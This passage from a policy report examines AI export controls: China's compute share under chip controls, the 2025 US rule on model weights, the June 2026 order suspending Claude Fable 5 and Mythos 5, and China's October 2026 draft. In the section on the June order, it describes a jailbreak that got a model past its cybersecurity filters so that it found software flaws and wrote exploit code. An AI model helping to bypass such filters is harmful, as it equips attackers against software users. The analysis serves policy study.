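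Shares of the world's computing power are harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, which implies that China held about 9% at the end of 2025, not counting chips it rented abroad. The five largest American owners held 71%. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share at 21% and the United States' at 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*), but his figures cover computing capacity in general, not just AI chips.

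The controls explain only part of the gap. Goldman Sachs projected that the five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's main companies, Heffernan reports. That is about 7.5 to 1, close to the ratio of about 8 to 1 in computing power (71% to 9%). The two ratios cover different years and somewhat different groups of companies, and Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. Even so, China would probably trail without any controls, because its companies have less money to spend. Beijing also causes some of the shortage. The H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, and the Institute for Progress put China's whole supply in 2026, including rented and smuggled chips, at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

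Satellite evidence is consistent with the estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated that its working chips were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

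The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' data centres. On Arena in March 2026, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under Arena's formula, this 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Summaries report the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the ranking's zero point is arbitrary. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models lag by 6.5 months. It calculates that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power for training should put its models about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers make up roughly half of that through distillation.

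If so, the controls have slowed Chinese models less than the chip shortage would suggest, though the calculation depends on a formula for how much capability extra computing power adds. Chinese models could also lag only slightly despite a severe shortage, because a developer can put its scarce chips into training and leave few for customers. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule on rented computing power could add about six months to the American lead if the government enforces it. Brokers may be able to lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead.

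### Which aims tolerate the leaks

In a press release, BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". That phrase covers several aims, some of which can be achieved despite far more evasion than others.

| Aim | What would defeat it | Does it tolerate the present leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Chinese developers some months behind | Enough chips to match the largest American training runs | Mostly |
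| Limit how many users or AI agents China can serve | Chips in proportion to the use | Mostly |
| Slow China's chip industry | Good substitutes for a few kinds of tools and memory | Yes for chips, much less for tools |
| Stop any Chinese developer from training a model with 10^26 operations | About 10,000 H100s for six months | No |
| Keep AI away from China's armed forces | A few servers and a published model | No |

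For the first two aims, as in fighting spam, every additional obstacle helps. If smuggling and renting supplied nearly half of China's computing power, stopping either would leave China with less. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling can supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap with the largest American companies. The benefit of the controls shrinks in proportion to the leaks, and the government has to weigh the remaining benefit against Nvidia's lost sales and any help the controls give Huawei.

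A smuggled chip does little damage to the third aim, because it doesn't teach SMIC how to make one. A smuggled lithography machine could do more harm, since it would produce chips for years. But these machines are huge, few companies make them, and the manufacturer has to service them regularly, so they are much harder to smuggle than a server, which can be shipped labelled as tea.

The controls cannot achieve the last two aims. Even 10,000 chips, the low end of the CNAS range, are about enough for a 10^26 run if somebody gathers them in one place. The Horinger site could finish such a run in 24 days on Huawei chips, if its software kept them as busy as H100s are assumed to be in Step 6. An army that wants a model to translate intercepted messages can download an open-weight one and run it on a few servers, without training its own.

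## Worked case: Export controls on AI models

Governments have also tried to control the export of models themselves. The United States did so twice, with a rule in January 2025 and an order to a single company in June 2026. China published a draft of its own in October 2026. The 2025 rule and the Chinese draft mainly concern the weights. The June order also covered any foreigner who used the model over the internet.

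### The 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chip sales, also controlled exports of the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight" models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, which probably no model had yet reached. ChinaTalk (2026) traces the figure to Biden's 2023 order. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable, so officials could presumably have raised it as published models improved.

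A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, unless the recipient was a company from one of a few allied countries and stored them securely. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced in foreign data centres that ran on controlled chips, even if somebody later fine-tuned or rounded the weights. Moving a training run to such a data centre would not have freed a developer from the rule. A Brazilian company that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips, for example, would have needed American permission to send the weights to Argentina.

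The licence itself would have changed little for a company such as OpenAI, which keeps its weights secret for commercial reasons. Thieves don't apply for licences either. The storage conditions would probably have mattered more. If a connection was fast enough to carry the weights out within six months, the company holding them had to restrict it to a narrow interface, such as one that only answers questions. For a file of 1.4 terabytes, that means any connection faster than:

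1.4 × 10^12 × 8 / (182 × 86,400) ≈ 712,000 bits a second

Most home internet connections are faster than that, so the condition would have covered nearly every useful link to the servers.

BIS published the rule on 15 January and gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. The rule is good evidence of how officials would write a control on weights, but nobody knows whether it would have worked.

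### The exclusion for published technology

The rule did not restrict open-weight models. Its guidelines for approved data centres contained an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", which covered weights, data and code. This follows a general principle of American export law. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, do not apply to software or technology that has been published, meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publication. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exclusion to the First Amendment value of free access to information.

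Oddly, the exclusion means that a developer may need a licence to send controlled weights to one laboratory in Shenzhen, but does not need one to post the same file for the whole world, including that laboratory. There are two good reasons for this. Requiring a licence for something anyone can download would burden only the people honest enough to apply, and requiring a licence to publish would raise the prior-restraint problem from Step 2.

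Publishing an open-weight model makes the file impossible to recall and also takes it out of export law. The legal limit is easier to change than the practical one, because the exclusion for published files is a regulation. In 2020 the Commerce Department narrowed it so that files ready to print a gun stay under control even when somebody posts them online. A similar exception for weights would face a court challenge and would help only with models that nobody had published yet. Just Security argued that export controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective", and that officials should instead judge each model's risks and choose a suitable way to release it.

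### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block risky requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of their report.

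At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

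Checking nationality would have been hard even with more time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that people use a model through sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents as well as by logging in. Anthropic may know that its customer is a company in Ohio without knowing that the engineer typing the question is Canadian.

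The government never published the order, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the passage quoted by Tech Policy Press. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had confirmed the change.

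During those weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### Was the order lawful?

American export law covers shipments abroad, but its "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in Seattle who gives a Canadian colleague controlled source code has, in law, exported it to Canada. The June letter covered both kinds of export, requiring a licence to send the models abroad and to release them to foreign nationals anywhere.

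But people who use Fable 5 receive answers, not the weights. Harvard Law Review finds little support for treating this access as a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The 2025 rule's data-centre guidelines likewise controlled the storage of weights but did not prohibit giving customers access to a hosted model. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access.

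Commerce could reply that giving rivals access to a model amounts to releasing it gradually, because they can distill it. The essay in *Harvard Law Review* rejects this by analogy with object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes, with a lot of effort, work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. An answer that explains how to build one might count as technology, and the user does receive the answer. But that would justify controlling only those answers. To ban every use of the model, including help with a cover letter, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed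 about whether they could.

The provisions Commerce cited do not fit the order well either. One concerns military intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which seems closer to the government's stated concern. A control list entry for model weights would have given the department a stronger legal basis, but a year earlier the same administration had rescinded the rule that created it. Even that entry would have covered only people who could obtain the weights themselves, such as some of Anthropic's foreign staff.

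Rozenshtein, who wrote the day before the letter became public, thought the authority plausible. *Harvard Law Review*, which had access to the letter, called the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Based on the published material, the order's legal basis looks strongest for employees with access to the weights, doubtful for customers abroad and weakest for foreign customers inside the United States.

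A lawsuit might have settled the matter. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It employs Canadian programmers in Canada, and told the court that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, Business Standard reported. It argued that using a hosted model is not a release, and that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some sanctions.

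Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane. No judge had ruled on whether using a model is an export, so the government's retreat left the law unsettled, much as it had in Bernstein's fight over encryption software. Legion's chief executive had sued because he feared that officials could do the same to another company, and the outcome does not prevent that.

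### Was it wise?

Even if Commerce had the power to send the letter, sending it may have been a mistake. That depends largely on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. By the formula from Step 5, a control reduces the ability available to criminals by max(*D*, *F*) − *F*, where *D* is here the ability of the jailbroken Fable 5 and *F* is the ability of the best model they could use instead.

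Anthropic presented evidence that the difference is zero. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had found some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says all of them managed it. Rozenshtein quotes a very different account from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

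The government has not published the evidence behind its view. Anthropic ran its own tests, but they covered only the flaws in the report, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the technique was probably as narrow as the company claimed.

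Restricting the models by nationality is hard to defend on either account. An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a Canadian can. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it would have cut off its own foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped fix the flaw, and left American criminals with access. The order dealt with the danger only because Anthropic could not apply it as written and shut off access for everyone.

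It also drew criticism. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them would suffer, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, quoted a security researcher who had seen the findings as calling the response an "own goal" for national defence.

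Officials who believed that a model had just made serious cyberattacks easier needed something they could use the same day. Rasser (2026) observes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, so the order looked like a punishment whether or not it was one.

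Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for jailbreaks. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes and how easily people can find it. The first score is essentially the comparison between *D* and *F*. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when a shutdown is justified, but the regulator should not leave the scoring to the companies.

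### China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of restricted technologies. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence to export the other 26. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 23 of the 40 concern AI. The public had until 15 November to comment.

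A large model falls under the draft if it meets any one of several conditions, including:

- a training run of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place among the world's top ten in public rankings.

The threshold of 10^26 operations would have made no difference at first. ChinaTalk reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. If Chinese training runs grew fivefold a year, as those of the leading models have, they would reach the threshold in about a year, but the chip shortage may slow them.

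Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already had more than 2 trillion weights. Many Chinese developers save computing power by building models that use only a small part of their weights for each word. A count of training operations understates these models' capability, so the number of weights is a better guide. But the number of weights is easier to manipulate, because a developer can stay under a 2 trillion threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

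A strong model of that size would probably still qualify through its ranking. This condition is the vaguest. The ministries name no ranking body, and they would count specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and even how often people use a model, so a cheap, mediocre model could qualify by being popular.

The licence would cover weights, source code and training methods. Shivam, citing Reuters, writes that the commerce ministry said access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not be controlled. A German company could therefore keep sending questions to a covered model in Hangzhou, but might be unable to download the next version. The Indian Express opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* offers a plausible reason for this exemption. Foreign users of a hosted model still depend on a Chinese supplier, while those who hold the weights do not.

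Under the American exclusion, publishing a file takes it out of export control, but the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public, so a developer would need permission before publishing a new covered model. According to the Indian Express article, open-weight models would get "automatic licensing", which is meant to be quick and procedural. But officials could later slow or stop the approvals, and a company such as Moonshot, whose staff and offices are in China, could hardly ignore a refusal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, also reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models but has chosen not to for now.

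A registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance and give details of the recipient and the intended use. ChinaTalk knows of no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover published weights.

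Registration also covers deals that put Chinese technology under a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects this rule to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese officials had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence, so a developer could not escape Chinese control by reincorporating abroad.

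The draft also gives developers who expect to need a licence a reason to publish large models before the final version arrives. That would be a serious flaw if Beijing's main aim were to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. But the list also includes chip designs and computing clusters, which suggests that leverage and industrial policy matter at least as much. A government can have leverage over future models even if older ones circulate freely.

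### After the weights are out

The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allows almost any use. Lawfare presents this as the market's response to the order and notes that Z.ai advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have prepared the release before it knew of the order, but the timing was very favourable. If researchers had found a dangerous jailbreak in GLM-5.2 a few days later, Z.ai could have trained a safer version, but no government order could have switched off the copies that people had already downloaded.

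The published exclusion is only part of the obstacle here. If Commerce had abolished it that week, the department could have ordered American sites to stop offering the file, but a hospital in Brazil that already had a copy could have kept using it without them.

| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Licence, with exceptions for allies | Licence | Licence |
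| Foreigners' use of a hosted model | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| Publishing weights for the first time | No licence | Did not arise | Licence, reportedly automatic |
| Copies already public | Not covered | Did not arise | Not covered |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Judging by the American and Chinese measures, these chokepoints include the period before publication, when a government can require permission or secure storage, and the supply of chips for training a successor. Hosting companies may be another, though it is unclear whether US export law can make them refuse customers.

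For open-weight models, the moment before publication matters most. A duty to test a model before release would apply at that moment without treating publication as an export. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that on 4 August officials told AI companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the voluntary reviews Trump had ordered in early June.
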